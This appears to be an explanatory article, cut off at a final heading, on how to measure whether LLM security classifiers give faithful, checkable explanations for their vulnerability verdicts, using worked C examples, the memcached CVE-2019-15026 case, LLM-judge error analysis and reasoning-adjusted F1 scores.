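# Measuring whether explanations from LLM security classifiers are faithful, consistent and checkable

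## What a security classifier's explanation is and what can be measured about it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example to crash the program or read private data. Developers search for such flaws with tools that scan source code for risky patterns and with tests that feed a program hostile input. They now also give source code to large language models (LLMs) and ask whether it is vulnerable. An LLM used this way is a security classifier. It returns a *verdict*, a label such as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", and usually an *explanation*, a reason for that verdict in ordinary language. Researchers have mostly scored the verdict. Scoring the explanation is a separate problem because a model can reach the right label for a wrong reason.

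### What the classifier receives and returns

In its smallest form the task covers a single function. This invented one copies a name into a 32-byte buffer and prints a greeting:

```c
1  void greet(const char *src, size_t len) {
2      char name[32];
3      if (len > sizeof name)
4          return;
5      memcpy(name, src, len);
6      name[len] = '\0';
7      printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
8  }
```

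A classifier might return:

```
verdict:     vulnerable
root_cause:  The check on line 3 lets len equal 32, so line 6
             writes one byte past the end of name.
```

This explanation is right. C numbers the bytes of `name` from 0 to 31. Line 3 rejects lengths above 32 but allows 32, and line 6 then writes a zero to position 32, outside the buffer. The *root cause* of a flaw is the condition and the operation that together make it possible. Here, those are a length of exactly 32 and the write on line 6. Changing `>` to `>=` on line 3 removes the flaw.

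Most benchmarks treat detection as mapping code C to a label Y, either 0 or 1, and reward a model for a high P(Y | C), the probability of the right label given the code. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a pair (Y, R), where R is reasoning that identifies the root cause and what triggers it. The target becomes P(Y, R | C), so a right label with wrong reasoning counts as a failure. The models receive the function with surrounding code, such as its callers and type definitions, and fill in a structured reply much like the one above.

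Commercial tools take in more code and return more detail. According to its documentation, OpenAI's Codex Security scans a whole code repository commit by commit, tests likely flaws in an isolated environment, and presents ranked findings with evidence and suggested patches. Anthropic's comparable product, Claude Security, divides each finding into fields that can each be wrong while the others are right: what the flaw is, which files and lines support the finding, how an attack would work, the model's reasoning, and how to fix the flaw.

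### CVE, CWE and vulnerable–patched pairs

To score a verdict or an explanation, an evaluator needs code whose flaws people already understand. Two public catalogues help. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers each publicly known vulnerability, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of weakness. For instance, CVE-2019-15026 is a flaw in memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-15026* (2019), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under CWE-125, out-of-bounds read.

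Neither a CWE number nor a CVE description identifies a flaw's root cause. A CWE number covers many unrelated flaws, so a model can pick the right number and still point at the wrong line. The CVE description is often a single sentence. The description in the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-15026 Detail* gives the program version, the kind of error and a function name, but not which call goes wrong or why. Lu and colleagues consider such descriptions too brief to grade reasoning against, so they also use the fix and the developers' discussion.

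The fix also supplies a second test item. A *vulnerable–patched pair* is the same function before and after a known flaw is fixed. The two versions of `greet` differ by one character. Variable names, coding style and risky-looking calls stay the same, so a classifier that relies on those cues will give both versions the same verdict. Lu and colleagues treat the pair as one test, in which the model should both identify the cause in the vulnerable version and recognise that the patched version is safe.

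### Scoring the verdict

Suppose a classifier examines 200 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. A *confusion matrix* sorts its verdicts into four groups:

| | Verdict: vulnerable | Verdict: not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (20) | 12 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) |
| Not vulnerable (180) | 18 false positives (FP) | 162 true negatives (TN) |

Evaluators usually report four figures from it.

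- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / 200 = 174 / 200 = 87%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: TP / (TP + FP) = 12 / 30 = 40%.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 12 / 20 = 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48.

When 90% of the functions in a test set are not vulnerable, a program that always printed "not vulnerable" would be 90% accurate and find no vulnerabilities. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores true negatives and stays low unless precision and recall are both reasonable. But a program that gives the same answer every time can still get a misleadingly high F1. On a test set made entirely of vulnerable–patched pairs, half the functions are vulnerable, so a program that always printed "vulnerable" would get 50% precision,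 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67.

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 do not depend on the explanation, so they would be the same even if the explanation gave the wrong cause for all 12 true positives.

### A right verdict with the wrong cause

Lu and colleagues found wrong reasoning behind 30.3% of correct verdicts in their tests. They illustrate the problem with a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, on a C function called `get_conn_text`, which writes out the address of a network connection as text. One branch handles Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine and use a file path as their address. That branch copies the path into a local buffer with `strncpy`. A later `sprintf` call assembles the final text in another buffer.

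The model correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but its explanation attributed the flaw to `sprintf`, on the grounds that the call writes without checking bounds. The real flaw was the `strncpy` call, which the explanation described as a partial mitigation and "good practice".

The function name, the branch and the calls match CVE-2019-15026, and OSV's *CVE-2019-15026* (2019), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links that CVE to `get_conn_text`. `strncpy` takes a destination, a source and a limit, and it reads from the source until it meets a zero byte or reaches the limit. The original code set the limit to the size of the destination, which was far larger than the source field that held the path (on Linux, typically 4,096 bytes against 108). If that field contained no zero byte, the call could read past its end. The fix in openSUSE's *File memcached-CVE-2019-15026.patch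 of Package memcached* (2019) bases the limit on the size of the source field.

A developer who followed the model's report would have replaced the `sprintf` call, probably with `snprintf`, which takes a size limit, and left the out-of-bounds read in the program. The replacement would probably have been unnecessary, because in the patched source that CentOS hosts, the code that prepares the buffer for `sprintf` reserves room for the longest possible path plus a prefix and a port number.

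Sources differ on how serious the real flaw is. NVD scores its severity at 7.5 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-15026 memcached* (2019) describes a low impact on confidentiality, because parts of the program's memory might leak, and a comment in the fix expresses doubt that the over-read can cause any actual problem. That doubt does not support the model's explanation, because the maintainers were concerned about `strncpy`, which the model had recommended.

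### Seven properties of an explanation

The memcached report named the wrong cause. *Root-cause match* measures whether an explanation names the cause established by experts or the fix, even if the wording differs. Lu and colleagues reject an explanation if it points to the wrong variable or check, omits an essential causal link, or stays generic. The measure requires a known answer, so it can be used on benchmarks but not on newly written code.

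*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that human judges can measure only plausibility, because people who could see how a model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also rule out expert-written reference answers as a test of faithfulness, because those record what the model should have relied on. By that argument, root-cause match cannot measure faithfulness, however careful the graders are.

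An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a faithful explanation in observable terms, as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs.

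*Rerun consistency* is the extent to which a model gives the same verdict, findings or named causes when it gets the same input again. LLMs usually pick their words partly at random. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that both answers and explanations can vary between identical runs, and conclude that a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness.

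An evaluator can check two more properties without knowing the right answer. *Code grounding* means that the code the model saw supports each claim in the explanation. *Internal consistency* means that the statements in an explanation agree with one another and with the verdict. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) defines both, calling grounding "code adherence", and gives an example of a grounding failure. A model correctly reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program reads memory that it has already released. But its explanation placed the release inside a function that only removes an entry from an index, although an out-of-date comment suggested that the function released the memory. An explanation would be internally inconsistent if it traced a flaw step by step and then concluded that the code is safe.

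*Checkability* is how easily a developer or a program can confirm or refute an explanation. A developer can test "Line 6 writes to `name[32]` when `len` is 32" in a minute, but can't test "Unsafe memory handling may lead to corruption" because it doesn't identify a line or condition. Hu and colleagues argue that free-form prose is hard to check because it mixes facts about the code with assumptions about functions the model never saw. Herrewijnen and colleagues use a related term, *actionability*, for whether an explanation helps someone decide and act. An explanation, such as the advice about `sprintf`, can prompt action without being easy to check.

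### How the properties come apart

The function `greet` is enough to show how most of them differ. Suppose a classifier labels a function vulnerable whenever it sees `memcpy` and a fixed-size buffer. It flags `greet` for this reason, then writes the correct explanation about a length of 32, perhaps because its training data contained many similar bug reports. The explanation is correct but unfaithful. One sign would be that the classifier still labels the patched version vulnerable, although the patch removed the stated cause.

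Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation seems too strong for code. A developer who correctly changes `>` to `>=` on a classifier's advice can confirm the repair against the program, however the classifier produced that advice. An unfaithful explanation harms anyone who takes it as evidence that the classifier can follow length checks, and then relies on the classifier for the next thousand functions.

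Suppose a classifier misses line 3 and reports that line 5 copies an unlimited number of bytes into the buffer. If that oversight produced the verdict, the explanation is faithful but wrong. It may also be plausible, since C programmers learn to distrust `memcpy`, and it is easy to check, since reading line 3 is enough to refute it. If all ten of ten runs return the same claim, the explanation is stable but wrong, with perfect rerun consistency and a root-cause match of zero.

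An explanation can also be grounded in the code and still give the wrong cause. For example, "The function never checks whether `src` is a null pointer" is true of `greet` and consistent with the rest of the reply, but it is unrelated to the known flaw.

### Explanations after the verdict and reasoning before it

The order of verdict and explanation matters because an LLM writes its reply in sequence, and each part can depend on everything before it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines two orders. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model takes an input, writes its reasoning, and then gives an output that depends on both. In post-hoc explanation, the model gives the output first, then writes an explanation based on the input and output. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes prompts for both orders in questions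 about images, asking either for the explanation before the answer or for a bare answer and then why the model chose it.

A security classifier's reply format can unintentionally determine whether the label or the explanation comes first. If the `verdict` field comes above `root_cause`, the model explains a label it has already written. Reasoning models write out long working before they reply, so for one function they can produce reasoning before the label and an explanation after it, and the two may disagree. An evaluator therefore has to state which text was scored. Lu and colleagues grade the `root_cause` field.

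The order also determines which experiments are possible. When reasoning comes first, an evaluator can cut or alter it and see whether the verdict changes. Editing an explanation written after the verdict cannot change that verdict, so the evaluator has to change the code instead and see whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies.

Writing the reasoning before the answer does not guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that reasoning can precede an answer without causing it, and that an explanation written afterwards can still be faithful. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give evidence from general questions outside security that a model's answer is often settled before it writes any reasoning.

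*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) recommends measuring how much the answer depends on the prior reasoning separately from how faithful the explanation is. A verdict might depend heavily on the reasoning before it even though the model uses some of the words in a way no human reader would. Editing the reasoning would then change the verdict, but the reasoning would still mislead a developer who read it.

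Asking a model for an explanation can change its verdict. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes lowers accuracy. An F1 score from label-only prompts may therefore not hold for the same model when the prompt also asks for reasons, so an evaluator who wants to compare F1 with explanation scores should compute both from the same replies.

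## Grading an explanation against the known cause of a flaw

To measure root-cause match, an evaluator needs a trusted account of what causes the flaw (a *reference explanation*) and a way to decide whether the model's explanation agrees with it. A mistake in either changes the model's score even when its output is the same.

### Where reference explanations come from

The CVE description is the easiest reference to obtain because every catalogued flaw has one, but it may not identify the faulty call, as in the memcached case.

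The fix is more specific because it shows which lines the developers changed. But developers often change several functions in one commit, and some may not contain the flaw. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, collected functions from the fixes for recent CVEs. They kept a function only if it was the only one the commit changed, or if the CVE description named the function or its file. They then read 60 of the functions they kept and found that 10 did not contain the root cause. Some of the 10 only called the defective function, and others had just been changed in the same commit. Without this check, an evaluator would penalise a model for not finding a flaw in those 10 functions.

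A fix can also block a flaw somewhere other than its source. If a function copies too many bytes, the developers might leave it unchanged and add a length check to its caller. A reference based only on the changed lines would place the flaw in the caller, and a grader might reject an explanation that correctly placed it in the copy.

Commit messages and issue discussions can explain why the developers made a change. They can also contain early guesses that the developers later dropped, so someone has to work out which comment gives the final diagnosis.

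Some researchers have an LLM write the references. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to write explanations for almost 50,000 vulnerable code samples, guided by labels and supplementary information such as CVE descriptions. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of these explanations from each of their two datasets and rated 93.1% and 94.1% of them accurate. A correct explanation from a model would therefore not match the reference in the roughly 6% of cases where the reference is wrong.

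### Reasons written by experts

SecLLMHolmes, a benchmark presented in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023), is an early example of expert-written references. It has 228 test cases: 48 programs written by the researchers, 30 from real projects, and 150 with alterations such as renamed variables. Three security experts divided 48 randomly chosen cases among themselves, wrote a reason of about 100 words for each, and then discussed the reasons until they agreed. Their reported Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first author then wrote the other 180 reasons alone, so the 0.93 is weak evidence for the reliability of those references, which are 79% of the total.

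One of the programs shows why a careful reference helps. It replaces special characters in a string so that a web page can display them safely, and it reserves four bytes of output for each byte of input. But an ampersand becomes `&amp;`, which takes five bytes, so a string of ampersands overflows the buffer. A version of Google's PaLM 2 correctly labelled the program vulnerable, but gave the wrong reason, that the program never checks the length of the input. The program does check, and exits if the input has 32 or more characters. A grader who knew only that the flaw was an out-of-bounds write might have accepted the model's explanation.

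Ullah and colleagues report a "correct reasoning rate", which leaves out correct answers given without a reason. With one prompt, PaLM 2 answered 24 of 48 cases correctly, gave reasons for 15 of those answers, and got 14 of the reasons right. Its correct reasoning rate is therefore 14 / 15, or 93%. If all 24 correct answers are counted, the share with correct reasons is 14 / 24, or 58%.

SecLLMHolmes has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its programs and reasons in training. More recent evaluations tend to use existing evidence about real flaws instead of reasons written from scratch. Liu and Böhme use 50 functions with flaws disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of the main model they test. Their reference for each flaw combines the CVE description, the commit message and the patch, and an explanation has to match both the root cause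 and the conditions under which the flaw occurs. Lu and colleagues combine similar evidence in their dataset. This approach still needs experts, mainly to confirm that each function contains its flaw.

### Scoring by shared words

The fastest way to compare an explanation with a reference is to measure how similar the two texts are. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures the share of the explanation's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, developed for summaries, counts shared words or sequences and also accounts for how much of the reference the explanation covers. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches words with similar numbers, so it can give credit for synonyms.

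None of these scores directly tests whether two explanations name the same cause. Take an invented reference for a flaw like the one in memcached, where `src` holds the path and `dst` is the larger buffer that receives it:

```
Reference:      strncpy may read past the end of src because
                the limit passed to it is the size of dst

Explanation A:  strncpy may read past the end of src because
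                the limit passed to it is the size of src

Explanation B:  The copy length comes from the destination buffer,
                so an unterminated source causes an overread
```

Explanation A changes one identifier, which reverses the diagnosis. The fix is to use the size of `src` as the limit, so a developer who believed A would undo it. Explanation B gives the right cause in different words.

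Explanation A and the reference each have 19 words and share 18 of them. ROUGE-1, which compares single words, gives A an F1 of 2 × 18 / (19 + 19) = 0.95. B has 15 words and shares only two with the reference, both of them "the", so its score is 2 × 2 / (15 + 19) = 0.12.

| | ROUGE-1 | BLEU (sequences of up to four words) | Right cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.95 | 0.94 | No |
| Explanation B | 0.12 | 0 | Yes |

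BERTScore would probably score B higher, because "destination buffer" and `dst` mean much the same thing here. But it would also give A a very high score, since 18 of its 19 words match the reference and the other is a similar kind of word.

Ullah and colleagues count two explanations as similar if their ROUGE score exceeds 0.34. By that rule A would pass and B would fail. They report that ROUGE was right on 43 of 50 pairs they checked by hand, but they chose 0.34 because it worked best on those pairs, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Their final grade is a majority vote among GPT-4, ROUGE and a second measure of text similarity, so the two similarity measures can outvote GPT-4 when it correctly rejects an explanation that gives the wrong cause.

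*LLaVul* (Jararweh, Adams and colleagues, 2025) relies on BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and a related measure to evaluate a model that answers questions about vulnerable code. For CVE-2017-12595, a flaw in a program that parses PDF files, the reference answer describes a denial of service through "stack consumption and segmentation fault". LLaVul's answer closely matches the reference's structure and surrounding wording, but gives a different cause, "buffer under-read and application crash".

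LLaVul beat every other model by a wide margin on these scores, with a BLEU score of 0.168 against 0.017 for the next best model. However, an LLM wrote both the reference answers and the answers LLaVul trained on, so LLaVul had learned the phrasing that raises these scores. On a test set that was half vulnerable and half safe, the verdicts LLaVul generated were right only 52% of the time. CodeT5, an older model, had a BERTScore of 0.82, although it answered the question about the PDF flaw's impact with "Parse a content stream of a single object."

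### Human graders and rubrics

People can recognise the same cause in different words, but they need a rubric that defines what to reward. Mao and colleagues defined three criteria for LLMVulExp, a method that trains open models to detect and explain vulnerabilities. An explanation is *accurate* if it correctly identifies and describes the flaw, *clear* if a developer can easily follow it, and *actionable* if it includes practical advice for a repair. Two of the researchers independently gave each explanation a yes or no on each criterion, then resolved their disagreements. Their kappa was 0.76.

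Scores on the three criteria can change in opposite directions between datasets. On SeVC, a dataset of code fragments, the reviewers rated 91.1% of LLMVulExp's explanations accurate and 81.4% clear. On DiverseVul, which has longer functions from real projects, they rated 73.3% accurate and 94.1% clear. An average over the criteria would have hidden most of the drop in accuracy.

Reviewers can also approve bad advice. Mao and colleagues present one explanation as meeting all three criteria. It correctly reports that a C++ program uses `delete` on stack memory, which the program should never release by hand because it is reclaimed automatically when the function returns. But the explanation then recommends releasing the memory with `free`, which would replace one memory error with another. Its other suggestion, allocating the memory with `new`, would work. The researchers repeat the `free`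 suggestion in their own commentary.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of flaws in C, C++ and Python from 0 to 2 on two criteria. For *correctness*, 2 means the right type, location and root cause, 1 means the right type with a wrong location or incomplete cause, and 0 means a wrong type or a fundamentally incorrect explanation. For *comprehensiveness*, 2 requires the type, location and cause, plus a way to either exploit or repair the flaw. One practitioner graded every explanation against CVE metadata, such as the affected lines and a description of the patch, so the study doesn't measure how often a second grader would have agreed.

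The scores were very high. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.942 over the two criteria, and 93.6% of its explanations got full marks on both.

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected | Mean correctness | Mean comprehensiveness | Explanations with 0 for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 1.956 | 1.928 | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 1.954 | 1.814 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.7% | 1.862 | 1.846 | 6.1% |
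| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 1.845 | 1.833 | 6.8% |

The choice of functions probably explains part of this. Every function in the study was vulnerable, so no model could lose marks for reporting a flaw in safe code, and every model had 100% precision. Lira and colleagues also say they graded explanations of "detected vulnerabilities", although they describe the sample as 251 functions drawn from all those analysed, the same ones for each model.

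The graded sample seems to have contained few of the vulnerabilities that GPT-4.1 Mini missed. The model called 24.4% of the vulnerable functions safe, and an explanation of why a vulnerable function is safe should score 0 for correctness. A representative sample of 251 would therefore contain about 61 zeros, but the practitioner gave 17. Either the sample left out many of the missed functions or the practitioner graded them leniently. If all the graded explanations came from detected flaws, counting each miss as a 0 would lower GPT-4.1 Mini's mean correctness from 1.845 to about 1.39, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 1.956 to about 1.91.

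The models may also have recognised some of the flaws. The functions came from a public dataset of CVEs, and Lira and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have seen the CVE reports and patches in training.

### Whether better detectors give better explanations

Lira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality largely reflects detection quality, because the two GPT models were worse at both. Four models are not much evidence for this, and the results are mixed. GPT-5 Mini detected 15 percentage points more of the flaws than GPT-4.1 Mini, but the two models' explanations scored almost the same. Gemini 3 Flash detected slightly more flaws than Claude Haiku 4.5 but gave less comprehensive explanations. Lu and colleagues found wrong reasoning behind many correct verdicts, which also suggests that a good detection score is weak evidence of good explanations.

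In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a smaller DeepSeek model to describe functions from seven angles, such as how data moves and which checks guard memory. They told the models not to say whether the code was vulnerable. Two reviewers audited 420 explanations, seven from each model for each of 30 functions. One reviewer rated 97.6% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, and the other 99.5%. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 directly whether functions in a larger test set were vulnerable, it detected only 45.5% of the vulnerable ones.

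In one case, GPT-5.4 labelled a function from the QEMU emulator "not vulnerable" when it saw only the code. In a separate description of the function, it correctly noted the flaw, which was that no visible check kept an array index within range. A model can therefore describe code accurately and still mislabel it, so the audit measured something closer to code grounding than to root-cause match.

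The reviewers disagreed much more about the DeepSeek model. One rated 58% of its explanations fully correct and the other 66%. The rate of serious errors, meaning explanations rated worse than partially correct, was 21% (44 of 210) according to the first reviewer and 7% (15 of 210) according to the second. Overall, the two gave the same correctness label to 349 of the 420 explanations (83.1%). They disagreed on at most six of GPT-5.4's explanations, since one reviewer marked five as less than fully correct and the other marked one, so they agreed on only about 69% of DeepSeek's.

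The two reviewers' kappa was 0.501, where κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Since p₀ was 0.831, pₑ was about 0.66. The reviewers would have agreed on about two-thirds of the explanations by chance because both used the label "correct" so often.

More accurate descriptions made little difference to detection. Trad and colleagues trained classifiers on code paired with descriptions from either GPT-5.4 or the DeepSeek model. F1 was at most 0.8 percentage points higher with GPT-5.4's descriptions. Partly wrong descriptions often still mentioned the relevant operations, and the classifier also had the code as input. The errors would cause more trouble for a developer who relied on the descriptions.

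### How well LLM judges agree with people

Human grading is slow, so many researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the explanation against a rubric and often a reference.

Liu and Böhme report one of the better results. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether findings from five auditing methods matched the known flaw. Four of the methods ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts or settings, and the fifth used it for its language-model part. They chose a judge from another company because models tend to favour text from their own family. Two doctoral students in security independently graded 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge's decisions matched theirs on 48 (96%). With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. Most findings did not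 match the known flaw, so a judge that rejected everything would probably have matched the students' grades more than 80% of the time.

Both times the judge erred, it rejected a correct explanation. Liu and Böhme also checked every match the judge accepted in the whole evaluation and found only one wrong acceptance. They did not check every rejection, so the remaining errors mostly make the methods look worse than they are. By the judge's count, their own method found 39 of the 50 flaws (78%). They examined the other 11 and found that the judge had wrongly rejected the explanation for two of them. Counting those would raise the result to 82%.

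GPT-4 also agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 pairs in Ullah and colleagues' study. GPT-3.5 did much worse in Mao and colleagues' study. On DiverseVul, human reviewers rated 73.3% of LLMVulExp's explanations accurate, while GPT-3.5 rated 96.4% accurate. In a sample of 224, the reviewers found about 60 inaccurate explanations and GPT-3.5 rejected about 8. Even if all 8 rejections were right, GPT-3.5 caught fewer than one in seven of the inaccurate explanations.

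Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the automated grades closely follow the human ones. They compare the share of explanations that met all three criteria, and some of those totals are close because the judge's errors partly cancel out. On DiverseVul, the judge was far more lenient than the reviewers about accuracy and stricter about actionability. The judge, GPT-3.5, had also written the explanations that LLMVulExp learned from, so it may have been more likely to accept LLMVulExp's mistakes. Liu and Böhme's judge was a much newer model and had the patch to compare against. A structured audit like Hu and colleagues' can do better than an LLM judge.

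### Agreement on different criteria

A judge can be more reliable on one part of a rubric than another. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) studied explanations of why a software test failed. Twelve people, mostly computer science students, graded 24 explanations with a short description of the true cause beside them. Three LLMs graded the same explanations. Each grade was a pass or a fail.

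| Criterion | Average agreement between judges and people | Explanations that people passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 74% | 78% |
| Gives usable next steps | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges can reliably stand in for people on every criterion except brevity. The last column casts doubt on this, because a program that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time, at least as often as the judges did on average. People passed most of the explanations, so the study had few bad ones for testing whether the judges could recognise them.

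Some evidence suggests that the scores are still useful. Porbeck and colleagues gave explanations to a model that had to repair the bug. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and one group of prompts, 89% of repairs succeeded with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, compared with 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter and 50% without an explanation. Some of this gap may arise because some bugs are easier both to explain and to repair.

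LLM judges may agree with one another without agreeing with people. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested whether quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, makes the model's explanations worse. They asked 48 people to rate explanations of how pairs of sentences relate, and gave LLM judges the same task. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but their ratings correlated weakly or even negatively with people's ratings, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality were small and that the judges relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

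The people in that study rated how trustworthy and coherent an explanation seemed, so the result mainly concerns plausibility. Deciding whether an explanation blames `strncpy` or `sprintf` is a more definite task, and judges may do better at it. But even if three judges agree, an evaluator still has to compare their judgments with people's, because all three could share the same bias.

### How judge errors change a reported error rate

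Suppose a judge rejects 80% of explanations that give the wrong cause and 5% of those that give the right cause. An evaluator uses it to grade 1,000 explanations from each of two models. Model A gives the wrong cause in 10% of its explanations and model B in 30%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with the wrong cause | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong explanations that the judge rejects | 80 | 240 |
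| Right explanations that the judge rejects | 45 | 35 |
| Reported error rate | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 93.5% | 90.5% |

The judge underrates model A and overrates model B, which shrinks the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 15. Its grades are correct more than 90% of the time for both models, but that rate doesn't measure the direction of its errors.

If *e* is the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong explanations that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of right explanations that it rejects, then:

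reported rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards:

*e* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For model A this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true rate.

The correction works only if *s* and *f* are right for the model being graded. Suppose a third model, C, comes from the judge's own family and gives the wrong cause 14% of the time. If the judge rejects only half of C's wrong explanations and 2% of its right ones, the measured error rate is 0.50 × 0.14 + 0.02 × 0.86 = 8.7%. C then appears better than A, although it is worse.

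Estimating *s* requires enough wrong explanations. A random sample of 50 from model A would contain about five, so one different decision by the judge would change the estimate by 20 percentage points. For each model, it is more efficient to check separate samples of the explanations the judge accepted and those it rejected. The evaluator can then estimate the model's true error rate by weighting the error rate in each sample by the share of that model's explanations the judge accepted or rejected.

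## Recomputing accuracy, recall and F1 so that explanations count

An evaluator can include explanation grades in the confusion matrix so that a correct verdict with the wrong cause no longer counts as a success. For each reply, Lu and colleagues combine whether the function is vulnerable, the model's verdict, and whether its explanation matches the reference.

### The scoring rules

| Function | Verdict | Explanation | Ordinary count | Adjusted count |
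|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Match | True positive | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Mismatch | True positive | **False negative** |
| Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Ignored | False negative | False negative |
| Patched | Not vulnerable | Ignored | True negative | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False positive | False positive |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Match | False positive | **True negative** |

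A "vulnerable" verdict with the wrong cause becomes a false negative, because the model has not found the flaw. For example, the report that named `sprintf` as the cause in memcached would count as a false negative.

Lu and colleagues can count an alarm on a patched function as a true negative. Because the original flaw is gone, they define a "match" here as an explanation that recognises the fix or leaves out the repaired flaw, for example because it raises a different concern. They argue that such a reply can show a good understanding of the code.

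The scheme does not check the explanation behind a "not vulnerable" verdict, so a model that labels a patched function safe for a bad reason still gets a true negative. Lu and colleagues use the adjusted counts to compute four metrics, which they call reasoning accuracy, reasoning precision, reasoning recall and reasoning F1.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier examines 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 patched versions. It flags 80 of the vulnerable functions and names the right cause for 50 of those 80. It also flags 40 patched functions, and 5 of those alarms count as true negatives under the last row of the table.

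| | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 50 |
| False negatives | 20 | 50 |
| False positives | 40 | 35 |
| True negatives | 60 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 0.727 | 0.541 |

F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives 160 / 220 for the verdicts alone and 100 / 185 when explanations count.

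Reasoning recall can never exceed ordinary recall. The number of vulnerable functions stays at 100, and grading the explanations can only remove hits. If *h* is the share of hits with the right cause, then:

reasoning recall = *h* × recall

Here *h* is 50 / 80, or 0.625. When a paper gives both recall figures, dividing the smaller by the larger gives *h*, the share of hits the model explained correctly.

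Precision can move either way, because the adjustment removes both hits and false alarms. If *k* is the share of false alarms that remain false alarms, then:

reasoning precision = *h* × TP / (*h* × TP + *k* × FP)

Reasoning precision is lower than ordinary precision when *h* is smaller than *k*, as in the example, where *k* is 35 / 40, or 0.875. But if 20 of the 40 alarms on patched code qualified as true negatives, reasoning precision would be 50 / 70, or 71.4%. That is higher than the ordinary 66.7%, even though the classifier still gave the wrong cause for 30 of its 80 hits.

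Readers can also mistake reasoning precision for the share of alarms that a developer can rely on. In the example, 50 of the 120 alarms a developer receives name the right cause, or 41.7%. The published figure would be 58.8%, because the calculation leaves out 35 alarms: the 30 wrongly explained hits, now counted as false negatives, and the 5 alarms on patched code, now counted as true negatives. An evaluator who cares about developers' time should report the 41.7% as well.

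### Whether to excuse alarms on patched code

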